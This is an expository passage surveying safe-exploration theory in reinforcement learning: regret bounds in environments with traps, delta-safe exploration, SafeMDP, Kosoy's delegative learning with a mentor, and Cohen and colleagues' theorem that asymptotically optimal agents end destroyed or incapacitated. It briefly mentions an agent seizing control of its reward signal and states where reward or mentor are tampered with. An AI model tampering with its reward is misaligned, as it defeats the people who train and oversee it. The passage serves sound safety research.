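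No algorithm can remove this dependence. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for every learner, and for any sufficiently large $S$, $A$, $D$ and $T$ with $T \ge DSA$, there is an MDP of that size and diameter on which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. At the largest permitted value of $D$, $T/(SA)$, this bound equals $0.015\,T$. So when recovering from a mistake can take a sizeable share of the available time, worst-case regret is linear in $T$ even without traps. An infinite diameter doesn't always indicate danger, though, because a state that no policy can reach also makes $D$ infinite but does no harm.

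Fifteen years later the best results still rest on the same assumption. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, proved a lower bound on regret in a particular MDP $M$. It applies to "consistent" learners, whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ in every MDP of the class, which excludes an agent built for $M$ alone. Such a learner has regret of at least about $K(M)\log T$, where $K(M)$ is the least regret, in units of $\log T$, needed to collect enough evidence against every "confusing" alternative. A confusing alternative matches $M$ wherever the optimal policies of $M$ keep returning, but has different optimal policies. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, gave an algorithm that attains this bound.

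Both papers assume a finite diameter, and their account of learning shows why. A consistent learner must keep sampling inferior actions, roughly in proportion to $\log T$, to make sure they are still inferior. If one of those actions cannot be undone, the learner cannot sample it again. No learner is consistent in the Heaven or Hell problem, because every learner has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds.

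### Exploring only where return is probable

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) considered the assumption false for most physical systems, which would break before an agent had explored them to any useful extent. Their example of sensible exploration is a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who lifts it slightly off the ground, puts it down, and stays low enough that it would land safely if the motor were switched off.

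They turned this habit into a constraint. The agent has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics of the environment. It sets out from a home state $s_0$ with an exploring policy $\pi_o$, and at an unpredictable moment $T$ somebody recalls it. The exploring policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ that then brings the agent home with probability at least $\delta$:

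$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\Pr\big(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r\big)\Big]\;\ge\;\delta .$$

The agent can explore without further restriction among the policies that pass. The designer chooses $\delta$, and requiring certainty would rule out nearly every policy, since there is almost always a tiny chance of a crash.

Two simpler definitions of safety fail. The first marks certain states and actions as unsafe and forbids them, but Moldovan and Abbeel construct an MDP in which the same action in the same state belongs both to a policy that is safe at a level of 0.8 and to one that is certain to end in a dead end. The second requires only that a safe way back exists, which isn't enough if the agent doesn't know which way it is. For example, two paths might lead back from a ledge, one of them fatal. If the agent has no idea which, it has only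 an even chance of choosing the safe return policy, even though one exists.

The third shortcut is to plan as though the average of the possible dynamics were true, which can overstate the chance of recovery. If the only way home is through a door that is equally likely to be unlocked or permanently locked, the agent's probability of getting home is 1/2, however often it pushes. In the averaged model, each push opens the door with probability 1/2, so the agent would calculate a 99.9% probability of getting through within ten pushes.

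Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replaced the constraint with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. It does use the averaged dynamics, but it charges a penalty for every step whose outcome the agent is unsure of:

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\;P_{s,a,s'}-\mathbb{E}_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}]\big)\Big].$$

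Here $P_{s,a,s'}$ is the uncertain probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. In the door example, the penalty is $-1/2$ per push, and the estimated probability of getting home is 0. The true value is 1/2 and the naive average gave 1, so the method errs on the side of caution, here by a lot. An agent that uses it may leave safe places unexplored. In exchange, it can handle grids of up to 50 × 100 cells, and the constraint can be added to most existing methods that explore by giving unfamiliar actions a bonus.

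The agent must start with a prior belief about its environment. That belief must link different states, so that what the agent sees in one place changes its expectations about places it hasn't visited. If it treated every cell of the map as independent, it could learn that a cliff is dangerous only by going over it. The probability $\delta$ is also defined under this belief, so the guarantee is worthless if the prior is confidently wrong about the terrain.

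### Inferring safety from nearby states

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents a second method, SafeMDP, which makes the link between states explicit. Each state has an unknown safety score $r(s)$, and the agent must never visit a state whose score is below a threshold $h$. The agent can take noisy measurements of its current state's score. SafeMDP models the scores with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, and uses it to calculate a lower confidence limit $l(s)$ for every state.

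The agent also knows a number $L$ that limits how fast the score can change with distance $d$. It counts a new state $s$ as safe if some state $s'$ that it already trusts satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\ge\; h .$$

Suppose the threshold for a rover is 0, the lower limit at its present position is 0.6, and the score can fall by at most 0.2 per metre. Everything within three metres is then safe. Before entering a new state, the rover also checks that it can get there in one step from trusted ground and get back through states it counts as safe. It visits the state with the most uncertain score among those that could enlarge the trusted region, takes a measurement, and repeats the calculation.

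Turchetta and colleagues prove that with high probability the rover never enters an unsafe state, and that it eventually explores everything it could have reached safely, up to a chosen accuracy. It does not visit safe ground that it cannot reach safely, such as the far side of a ravine. They tested the method on digital terrain models. It needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which solves a large optimization at every step, because it determines what is safe separately from what is reachable.

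That efficiency depends on a strong assumption. The agent knows from the start where every action leads, and the transitions are deterministic, so it is uncertain only about the scores. An agent at the fork between Heaven and Hell does not know where its actions lead. The rover also needs a set of starting states known to be safe and a correct value of $L$. If the score can actually fall by 0.4 per metre, a spot three metres away that the rover has judged safe may have a score of −0.6.

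Constrained MDPs are the most common formal setting for safe learning with prior knowledge. They attach a cost to actions alongside the reward and require the expected total cost to stay under a limit. Plaut and colleagues describe two ways in which research in this setting avoids catastrophe during learning. In the first, the agent knows the safety constraint exactly, so it knows in advance which actions are catastrophic. In the second, the agent starts with a fully safe policy and departs from it as it learns, while the environment periodically resets. The second approach requires much less knowledge, and work from 2025 and 2026 does not need the resets, but someone must still certify that the initial policy is safe.

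### Delegating an action

All these methods need people to write down what they know before the agent begins. Kosoy observed that for any task a person can do, the necessary knowledge already exists but is hard to transfer, because so much of it is intuitive. In delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), the agent gets this knowledge from a helper while it works. Kosoy calls the helper an "advisor", and most later papers use the term "mentor".

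The idea went through several versions. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the mentor knew the environment and the reward, and it had to be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other. In Kosoy's post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), the agent could see its own rewards, and the requirements on the mentor were much weaker. The 2019 workshop paper states the idea most clearly.

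At each step the agent either chooses an ordinary action itself or takes a special action, written $\bot$, that lets the mentor choose instead. The mentor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees the action and the resulting state, but gets no explanation or list of forbidden actions.

Kosoy calls a mentor $\epsilon$-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still attainable.
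- With a probability greater than $\epsilon$, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for an agent with a long enough horizon.

The first condition concerns only permanent losses. A detour that wastes a thousand steps is allowed, because the reward it loses becomes negligible as the discount factor approaches 1. The second condition is weak, so a sane mentor can be quite bad at the task. In the two-armed bandit of the first section, no pull does permanent harm, so a mentor who tosses a coin is sane for any $\epsilon$ below 1/2. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would earn 1/2 per pull where 2/3 is possible, and its regret would be linear. To do well, the agent has to rely on the mentor for safety and learn about reward for itself.

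### The rule for when to delegate

The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, all equally likely. Each describes both the environment's transition probabilities and the mentor's habits, and in each the mentor is $\epsilon$-sane. The algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling, which Kosoy calls posterior sampling:

1. The agent samples a new hypothesis every $m$ steps and plans to follow a policy that is optimal under it.
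2. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses that it still holds. If under any of them the mentor would never take this action in this state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If the hypothesis it was following is among them, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that all the remaining hypotheses allow, and delegates when there are none.

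The second step works because a sane mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe. The agent doesn't need to have seen the mentor take that action in that state, as long as every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out gives the mentor some probability of taking it.

The lever from the first section illustrates the rule. One hypothesis is that the lever leads to Heaven, and the other is that it leads to Hell. A sane mentor never pulls it if it leads to Hell, and we assume the mentor pulls it one time in ten if it leads to Heaven.

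When the agent draws "Hell", it leaves the lever alone, which is allowed under both hypotheses. When it draws "Heaven", it wants to pull the lever, but the mentor would never do so under "Hell", so the agent delegates. If the mentor pulls, the agent knows it is in Heaven. If the mentor doesn't pull, that is slight evidence for Hell, and the first time this happens, the probability of "Heaven" drops from 0.5 to 0.474. With $\eta = 0.05$, the agent discards "Heaven" after the mentor has left the lever alone 28 times, and never delegates again.

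So the agent loses nothing if the lever leads to Hell. If it leads to Heaven, the mentor usually pulls it within the first two dozen or so requests, and the chance of 28 refusals in a row, after which the agent gives up, is about 5%. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.01 cuts the chance of giving up on a good lever to 1% and raises the number of requests to 44. If the mentor pulled a good lever only one time in a hundred, the agent would give up after 293 refusals at the original threshold.

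The Heaven or Hell argument does not apply here, because the mentor behaves differently in the two worlds and the agent can observe this before the lever is pulled.

An agent that never discarded unlikely hypotheses could delegate to its mentor far too often. For example, it would delegate at every door if it retained a single hypothesis, with a probability of one in a billion, under which the mentor would never open doors. The threshold lets the agent take calculated risks, but it makes the safety guarantee only probabilistic, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy bounds the probability of this by $\eta(N-1)$.

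### What the agent is promised

Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ stand for the length of time that matters to an agent with discount factor $\gamma$. Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1, as a share of the attainable reward, and proves that its average over the $N$ hypotheses is at most a constant $C$ times

$$\eta N \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{m} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{m\ln N}{\eta H}} \;+\; \frac{m \ln N}{\eta^2 H}\left(\frac1\epsilon+A\right).$$

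The first term is the reward lost because the agent sometimes discards the true hypothesis. The second comes from changing plans at the end of each interval, and $\kappa$ is roughly the most reward the agent can lose through a mistake short of a trap, averaged over the hypotheses. The third is the usual loss from exploring, which occurs when the agent follows a false hypothesis until its rewards fall below what that hypothesis predicts. The last comes from delegation, which replaces the planned action with whatever the mentor prefers.

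The designer chooses $\eta$ and $m$. A lower threshold shrinks the first term and inflates the last two, and longer intervals help the second at the expense of the others. The best compromise lets $\eta$ fall as $H^{-1/4}$ and $m$ grow as $H^{1/4}$. All four terms then shrink at the same rate, and for a long enough horizon the regret under every one of the hypotheses is less than

$$C\left(\frac{N^6 \ln N\,(1/\epsilon + A)(\kappa+1)}{H}\right)^{1/4}.$$

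As the horizon $H$ grows, the share of reward lost goes to zero, even when measured from the start. The number of delegations grows only as $H^{1/4}$, so an agent with a horizon ten thousand times as long needs about ten times as many delegations.

The proof uses two observations. First, while the true hypothesis survives, every action by the agent or the mentor preserves the best attainable long-run reward on average. Each interval can therefore end badly by only a small, recoverable amount. An ordinary regret proof would have to assume at this step that traps do not exist. Second, every delegation gives the agent information on average, because it delegates only when hypotheses with a combined probability of at least $\eta$ disagree with its plan about what the mentor might do. The agent starts with only $\ln N$ units of uncertainty, so it can't keep asking indefinitely. For the lever with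 $\eta = 0.05$, Kosoy's general formula for the information in one delegation gives a limit of about 365 requests, while the direct calculation gives at most 28.

The rate is slow. Halving the share of reward lost takes a horizon 16 times as long, and offsetting a doubling in the number of hypotheses takes one more than 64 times as long. With two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$, the expression in brackets falls to 1 at a horizon of about 1,100 steps for two hypotheses, 55 million for ten, and about $10^{14}$ for a hundred. Kosoy expected that other kinds of bound were possible, for instance in terms of the number of states and actions. The designer must also fix the horizon beforehand, because the threshold and the interval length depend on it.

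Plaut and colleagues mainly criticize the assumption of finitely many states, because an agent in such a world can eventually ask about every state, while in reality the same state never comes up twice. They describe Kosoy's bound as growing in proportion to the number of states, but the theorem's bound depends on the number of hypotheses, and the number of states can affect it only through $N$ and $\kappa$. Some years after Kosoy's result, they proved a bound for infinite state spaces. They acknowledge, however, that Kosoy's agent can come to outperform its mentor, whereas theirs aims only to match it.

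Going beyond Markov decision processes is harder than going beyond finite ones. Kosoy's *Why DRL doesn’t work for arbitrary environments* (2017) gives a counterexample with three actions and two hypotheses that no agent of this kind can learn to tell apart in time. By the time the third action has been taken, the agent's choices no longer matter. The mentor is sane under a definition that excludes only large permanent losses. Kosoy considered a stricter definition that would also exclude losses "minor in size but far away in time", but feared that no realistic mentor could meet it.

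### Asking for a trial run

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) proposed a source of help that, unlike the mentor in Kosoy's scheme, doesn't need judgement. The learner specifies a policy and asks for a rollout, a record of what happens when something other than the learner carries out that policy. The learner can therefore find out where an irreversible action leads without taking it.

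Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps in a large class of MDPs with traps. Up to logarithmic factors, this is the same rate in $T$ that UCRL2 achieves in MDPs without traps. The rollouts the algorithm requests contain only about $\log T$ transitions in total. In small grid worlds it did better than UCRL and R-Max, two standard algorithms that assume every mistake can be undone.

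The bound is less uniform than this sounds because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, it contains a parameter, $\gamma^*$, whose value depends on the environment. Some such dependence is unavoidable with so few requests. Suppose that an irreversible choice leads to one of two regions whose average rewards differ by $g$ per step. Telling them apart when rewards are noisy takes on the order of $1/g^2$ observations. That is a handful for a difference of 0.5 but about 10,000 for a difference of 0.01, while the natural logarithm of a million is 14. A learner that chooses wrongly in the second case loses 10,000 units of reward over a million steps, which is ten times the square root of $T$. The hard case for this method is therefore a permanent mistake that does modest harm, since a few rollouts are enough to reveal a disaster.

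Maillard and colleagues thus avoid having to find a wise mentor, but someone has to run the learner's policies, including the ones that end in a trap. A good simulator can do that. Without one, each request to run a policy may cause the loss the learner was trying to avoid.

### Does a safe mentor exist?

When Kosoy published early versions of DRL on an online forum, a reader asked why anyone should assume there is a mentor who can always avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes finds the best one. Which actions are catastrophic depends on what the AI is in the middle of doing, so the mentor would seem to have to thoroughly understand the AI's plans and its model of the world.

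Kosoy conceded much of this. It may be reasonable to assume that people act sanely when left to themselves, but not when they take over halfway through someone else's plan. Kosoy suggested that the mentor keep a diary, treated as part of the environment, that records the reasoning behind each action as fully as possible. An agent that does only what the mentor might do will then keep up the diary too, and the mentor can read it before taking over.

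The reader pressed the objection with the example of an AI building a nuclear reactor. If the mentor knows nothing about reactors, the mentor's next action might well be disastrous. Kosoy replied that the mentor would never start building a reactor without having seen an explanation of how it works, so the agent wouldn't either. Kosoy responded similarly to a worry about a gadget that turns out to be a self-replicating robot, saying that a mentor does not build strange machines without understanding them and that the agent may do only what the mentor might do.

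This is a good answer to the objection that the mentor has to supervise a mind cleverer than itself. A difficulty remains because the definition of sanity covers every state, including those the mentor would almost never reach alone. For example, if a plan has twenty steps and the mentor would choose each one with a probability of one in ten, the mentor alone would complete it with a probability of $10^{-20}$. The agent can complete it routinely once it has established that the mentor might take each step. This lets the agent surpass the mentor, but it also leads the agent to consult the mentor in situations far outside human experience. The diary is meant to address this problem, but Kosoy proposed it as an idea that still needed formal analysis.

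The word "never" in the first condition causes a separate problem. Suppose that an action leads to a trap one time in ten, and that a careless mentor takes it once without falling in. Every hypothesis under which the action is dangerous also implies that a sane mentor would not have taken it, so the agent now gives all of them a probability of zero. If the action yields a high reward, the agent will repeat it, and after 22 repetitions the chance that it has fallen into the trap is 90%, compared with 10% for the mentor's single slip.

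Kosoy's 2017 post extends the result to "corrupt" states, in which the reward signal and the mentor are no longer reliable, for instance because someone has tampered with them. Under suitable assumptions, the agent avoids these states as it does traps. Kosoy concedes that the requirement on the mentor is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". According to the post, this requirement also makes the theory unsuitable for the use Kosoy cared about most, having an AI prevent catastrophes, because the mentor must already be able to avoid all of them.

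A later variant relaxes this by allowing a small probability that the mentor's own policy loses long-term value. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with which Kosoy was affiliated, reported in its *New paper* (2019) that an agent of this kind can mitigate catastrophes its mentor could not have handled alone. Kosoy also proposed judging the mentor's sanity by the mentor's own beliefs about the world. The agent would then be guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible according to those beliefs, which may be mistaken. Building the agent would therefore at least look like the best available option to the person deciding whether to build it.

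## 2020: the proof that optimality in the limit ends in destruction or incapacity

Inq therefore achieves strong optimality. The standard has a drawback, which Leike stated in 2016 in a wording suggested by Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." *AIXIjs* (2017), John Aslanides's account of a software demonstration of these agents, repeated the point and advised readers to be skeptical of asymptotic optimality. Both remarks were informal, but in 2020 Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem, which required them to define what it means for destruction to stay within an agent's reach.

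### When an event is within reach

A context is a set of finite histories, and the agent is in a context at a given step if its history so far belongs to that set. For example, the histories in which the last reward was 0 form a context, as do those in which the lever is within reach. A context is decidable if a program can determine whether any given history belongs to it.

An event is a set of infinite histories, and it happens if the agent's whole history is in the set. Every context defines an event, which is that the agent is in that context at some point. But not every event can be defined by a context in this way, because no finite history can show that something never happens.

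An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a decidable context $\tau$ in which the agent finds itself infinitely often,
- a computable deterministic policy $\pi^E$,
- a number of steps $k$, and
- a probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

such that following $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps, starting on any of the occasions when the agent is in $\tau$, would make $E$ happen with probability at least $\varepsilon$. For a lever that kills the agent one time in a hundred, the context is "the lever is within reach", the policy is to pull, $k$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

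If no such combination exists, Cohen and colleagues say that the event becomes inaccessible. Roughly, this means that after some point the agent never has a recognizable opportunity to cause the event with even a small fixed probability.

The most important event is the agent's destruction, and the theorem does not depend on how one defines it. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer not to choose, since every simple definition has awkward cases. For example, an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stops receiving rewards, and under some theories of personal identity it would have survived. To answer sceptics who doubt that "destruction" picks out a precise set of histories, they treat a particular person as a probability distribution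 over answers to questions, fixed by the wiring of that person's brain. The event is then the set of histories for which, at some point, this person would answer yes with a probability above 0.9 when asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. The proof requires only that this set exists, even though nobody could write it down.

### The No Heaven assumption

The theorem has one condition on the true environment $\mu$, called the No Heaven assumption: the agent's value must not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. In symbols, with probability 1,

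$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 .$$

This assumption still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often. Suppose the reward is 1 at nine steps out of every ten and 0 at the tenth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value never rises above about 0.94, so the assumption holds. It fails if the zeros come only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the stretches of maximum reward between them grow without limit. When at least 44 steps of a stretch remain, the agent's value is above 0.99.

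Cohen and colleagues consider a case in which people decide to give an agent near-maximal rewards forever and design it to recognize this. The agent could then stop exploring, but that would amount to freezing its policy. An agent that seized control of its reward signal and set it permanently to 1 would also be in heaven in this technical sense, and the theorem would not apply to it.

### The theorem

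Let $\pi$ be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, and let the true environment satisfy the No Heaven assumption. Then for every event $E$, with probability 1, either $E$ happens or $E$ becomes inaccessible.

For destruction, this means that the agent eventually either is destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability incapacitated. The theorem covers every event, harmful or not. If an agent that meets the theorem's conditions always has some recognizable chance of doing something, such as leaking a password, flooding a building or finding a cure for a disease, it eventually does it.

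### Why the agent has to try everything

Nearly all of the proof goes into establishing Cohen and colleagues' Try Everything Lemma. The lemma applies to any decidable context that occurs infinitely often, any computable deterministic policy, and any number of steps $m$. With probability 1, a strongly optimal agent follows that policy for $m$ consecutive steps from that context infinitely many times.

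The one-step case shows the main idea. Suppose an agent has a safe action worth 1/2 per step and a lever it can always pull. After pulling the lever $n$ times without any benefit, it never pulls it again.

1. Construct a second world that behaves exactly like the true one until the lever has been pulled $n+1$ times. From that pull onward, every reward is 1. A program that can simulate the true world can simulate this one by adding a counter, so the second world is computable.
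2. The agent never makes pull number $n+1$. It therefore receives the same observations and rewards in both worlds, and it behaves the same way in both.
3. In the second world the best policy is to pull the lever at once, which has a value of 1.
4. The agent's own value in the second world stays close to 1/2. A randomized agent always has some chance of pulling, and this chance adds to its value. But if the chance did not shrink to nothing, the agent would sooner or later pull, so for an agent that never pulls, the addition goes to zero.
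5. The gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is therefore about 1/2, at every step, forever. The agent is not strongly optimal in the second world, although strong optimality requires success in every computable world.

So the probability that the agent stops after exactly $n$ pulls is zero. This holds for every $n$, since each $n$ has its own second world. These probabilities sum to zero, so the agent pulls the lever infinitely often with probability one.

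The agent does not have to believe in any of these second worlds. It may correctly think that the next pull has a one in a trillion chance of opening heaven. The standard still requires it to do well in the world where that pull opens heaven, and it can only find out whether it is in that world by pulling. One more pull does not satisfy the standard, because in another world heaven opens one pull later.

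Step 5 uses the No Heaven assumption. The gap equals 1 minus the agent's value, so if that value approached 1 in the true world, the gap would close even if the agent ignored the lever. The proof works with any ceiling below 1 on the agent's value. For example, an agent with a value of 0.95 still falls short by 0.05 each time it passes up the lever.

The result extends to longer sequences of actions by induction. If the agent takes the first step of a sequence infinitely often, then having just taken that step is itself a decidable context that occurs infinitely often. By the one-step argument, the agent takes the second step in that context infinitely often, and so on up to step $m$.

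Lattimore and Hutter had used the same kind of second world in a proof against deterministic agents. Their proof doesn't apply to Inq because its chance of trying a detour shrinks toward zero, but these chances add up to infinity over time, so Inq never permanently rules out any dangerous action.

### From trying everything to being destroyed

Suppose now that destruction is accessible infinitely often, with the policy $\pi^E$, the context $\tau$, the number of steps $k$ and the probability $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent follows $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps from $\tau$ infinitely often. Some of these runs may overlap, so keep only an infinite set of runs that do not. Each run multiplies the probability that the agent is still intact by at most $1-\varepsilon$. After $n$ runs,

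$$\Pr(\text{not yet destroyed}) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)^n ,$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Either the agent is destroyed, then, or the supposition fails and destruction has become inaccessible.

An agent cannot escape this result by breaking off a dangerous sequence whenever it notices a warning sign, if a program can recognize the sign and the sign keeps appearing. The sign's presence is then a decidable context like any other, so by the lemma, the agent must also continue the sequence from that context infinitely often.

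### A lever that kills one time in a hundred

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls of the lever and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Since a strongly optimal agent makes infinitely many pulls, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The lemma doesn't show how long this takes, because it gives no information about how often the pulls come. Suppose they come only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent then makes 20 pulls in its first million steps and has an 82% chance of surviving them. Its chance of survival falls below one half at the 69th pull, which comes at about step $3 \times 10^{20}$, or after more than nine trillion years at one step per second.

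So the theorem puts no limit on how long the destruction or incapacity can take to happen, and no theorem about asymptotic optimality could. Leike points out that such standards place no requirements on any finite number of steps, so an agent can be "arbitrarily lazy" and still meet them. For example, any strongly optimal agent remains strongly optimal if it is modified to do nothing for its first trillion steps. By the theorem, it still ends up destroyed or incapacitated, but someone who ran it for a billion steps would not see it explore.

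This weakens the theorem as a forecast about any particular machine, but it weakens the case for asymptotic optimality just as much, since an agent that meets the standard may do nothing useful within any period its owners care about. The theorem is better read as an argument against making asymptotic optimality a design goal, because that goal includes the agent's destruction or incapacity.

### Weakly optimal agents

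Cohen and colleagues state a similar theorem for weak optimality. A context occurs regularly if, in the long run, the fraction of steps the agent spends in it stays above some positive number. An event is regularly accessible if the context in the earlier definition occurs regularly. Under the No Heaven assumption, for a weakly optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

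The change matters when opportunities are rare. If the lever comes within reach once every thousand steps, an agent that neglects it falls short by 1/2 in the second world for a thousandth of the time. The average shortfall is 0.0005 and does not shrink over time, so a weakly optimal agent has to keep pulling the lever. If the lever comes within reach only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent may leave it alone forever.

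The published proof works for dangers that are one action away, like this lever, but it has a gap for longer sequences. It shows that certain moments cannot make up a fixed share of the agent's time, and then wrongly treats them as if there were only finitely many. Suppose that going up always pays 0.9 and going down pays 0, with a discount factor of 0.5. Take a weakly optimal agent that explores in random bursts, and forbid it to go down twice in a row for as long as the world behaves this way. If a second consecutive move down opened heaven, the agent would never find out. But setting out for that heaven is worth only 0.5, because the first move down pays nothing, so going up remains the best choice except just after a single move down. Those moments make up a share of the agent's time that shrinks to zero. The agent is therefore weakly optimal without ever trying the sequence, and it would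 never fall into a trap that lay behind two moves down.

The conclusion does hold for a sequence of $k$ steps if the agent's value stays clearly below $\gamma^{k-1}$, because pursuing the possible heaven is then worthwhile from the first step. For an agent with a value of 1/2, this covers sequences of up to seven steps with a discount factor of 0.9, and up to 69 with 0.99. The gap also makes little difference to the agents that theorists have designed. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the Try Everything Lemma even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

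### AIQI reaches the same end by a shorter route

AIQI, the 2026 model-free agent, is guaranteed only to end up with a value within a tolerance of the optimum, so the 2020 theorem does not directly cover it. The following is inferred from AIQI's definition, and Kim and Lee do not state it as a result.

As *A Model-Free Universal AI* defines it, AIQI takes each available action with a probability of at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$ at every step, where $\tau$ is its fixed exploration rate and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. It therefore follows any given deterministic policy for $k$ steps with a probability of at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^k$, whatever its history. If destruction is accessible infinitely often, each opportunity destroys AIQI with a probability of at least

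$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\tau}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right)^{k}.$$

This number may be tiny, but it does not shrink over time, so over infinitely many separate opportunities the chance of survival is zero. The argument uses neither AIQI's optimality nor the No Heaven assumption. AIQI would keep exploring in heaven and would eventually destroy itself there if it could.

Fixed exploration also restores the missing deadline. If AIQI has two actions, one of which is to pull the lever, and an exploration rate of one in a thousand, it pulls the lever by chance at least once in 2,000 steps on average. Its chance of survival falls to one half by about step 139,000 and to less than 1% by step one million, compared with 82% for the agent that pulls at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Dangers that take many steps to reach are much less likely to destroy it early. If a fatal sequence has ten steps, none of which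 AIQI would choose for reward, AIQI's chance of completing it at any one opportunity is about $10^{-33}$.

The lemma's proof suggests that keeping the tolerance but dropping the constant exploration would help only an agent that is already doing very well. With a tolerance of 0.1, an agent whose value is 0.95 can ignore a possible heaven, because the gap of 0.05 is within the tolerance. The proof still applies to an agent whose value stays below 0.9 by some margin, so that agent cannot ignore the possibility.

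### The demand to succeed in every world

The proof depends on worlds in which something that has failed a thousand times succeeds on the next attempt. A commenter raised this point under *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, the forum post in which Michael Cohen announced the result. The commenter explores by trying new foods and meeting new people, but has a good idea of what to expect and doesn't search the pavement for piles of cash. The paper's agent must perform well even in universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. A person who knows that these laws won't change can get optimal results without exploring so exhaustively.

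Cohen agreed that an optimal policy for the true world exists and that one could follow it. But the reader is only "pretty sure" that the laws of physics will stay the same. Cohen thought that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, one must either give up knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it, or risk destruction. Cohen's example was a society that chooses safety by slowing some areas of science because of the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some discovery might by default devastate civilization.

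The reader is right about what the theorem depends on. If an agent may assume that its world is a finite Markov decision process, it can exclude the second worlds, because in such a process the effect of an action cannot depend on how often the agent has tried it. But it is hard to exclude them for being too complex. Each one is the true world plus a counter and a number, and specifying the thousandth pull takes little more than ten bits. To rule such worlds out, a designer has to know that the rules of the environment do not change, and Cohen and colleagues aim their result at agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance.

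A narrower class of environments does not remove the danger either. Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed for low regret in environments where every mistake can be undone are well known to fall into traps if there are any. They consider their result novel because it shows that even asymptotic optimality, a much weaker standard, dooms an agent. They also consider the problem fundamental because it arises in general environments. If it arose only in finite Markov decision processes, one could hope that it would fade as AI improved, as they expect crashes by self-driving cars to do.

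An agent can also consider all these worlds without having to succeed in each of them. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs them and gives up on a button or lever once the remaining chance of success is too small. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, therefore asked why the paper ends by calling for more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents, when it could simply have recommended Bayes-optimality in place of asymptotic optimality.

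Cohen answered that the simplest kind of parenting would itself use a Bayes-optimal agent. How much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior. It balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal agent does, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right balance. If parents can steer it toward situations with a milder trade-off, one might as well use them.

### Whether a safe agent is incapacitated

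The word "incapacitated" in the theorem's title and summaries is stronger than its formal meaning, which is only that the agent has lost the ability to bring about one event. We would not normally call someone incapacitated because nothing nearby can kill them.

In a footnote, Cohen and colleagues defend describing an agent that cannot reach destruction as incapacitated. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which has never been able to destroy itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would have to lose a huge amount of ordinary capacity to be unable to destroy itself. Their example is a pen, which mental hospitals recognize as a means of self-destruction. A person who is not allowed to have one loses much more than a means of suicide.

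This is persuasive for an agent in a world like ours, where almost any useful power is also dangerous. Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought it rather unlikely that it would ever become physically impossible for anything, including the agent itself, to destroy the agent, and therefore expected the agent to be destroyed eventually.

Still, the formal definition of incapacity covers some cases that the word describes badly. Suppose that each pull of the lever halves its chance of killing the agent, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on. The agent can keep pulling forever, with a 98% chance of never dying from it. Destruction by the lever nevertheless counts as "inaccessible", because for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the chance of death eventually falls below $\varepsilon$ and stays there. The agent faces less risk than before and has lost nothing else. An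 agent whose owners kept improving its safeguards could be in a similar position.

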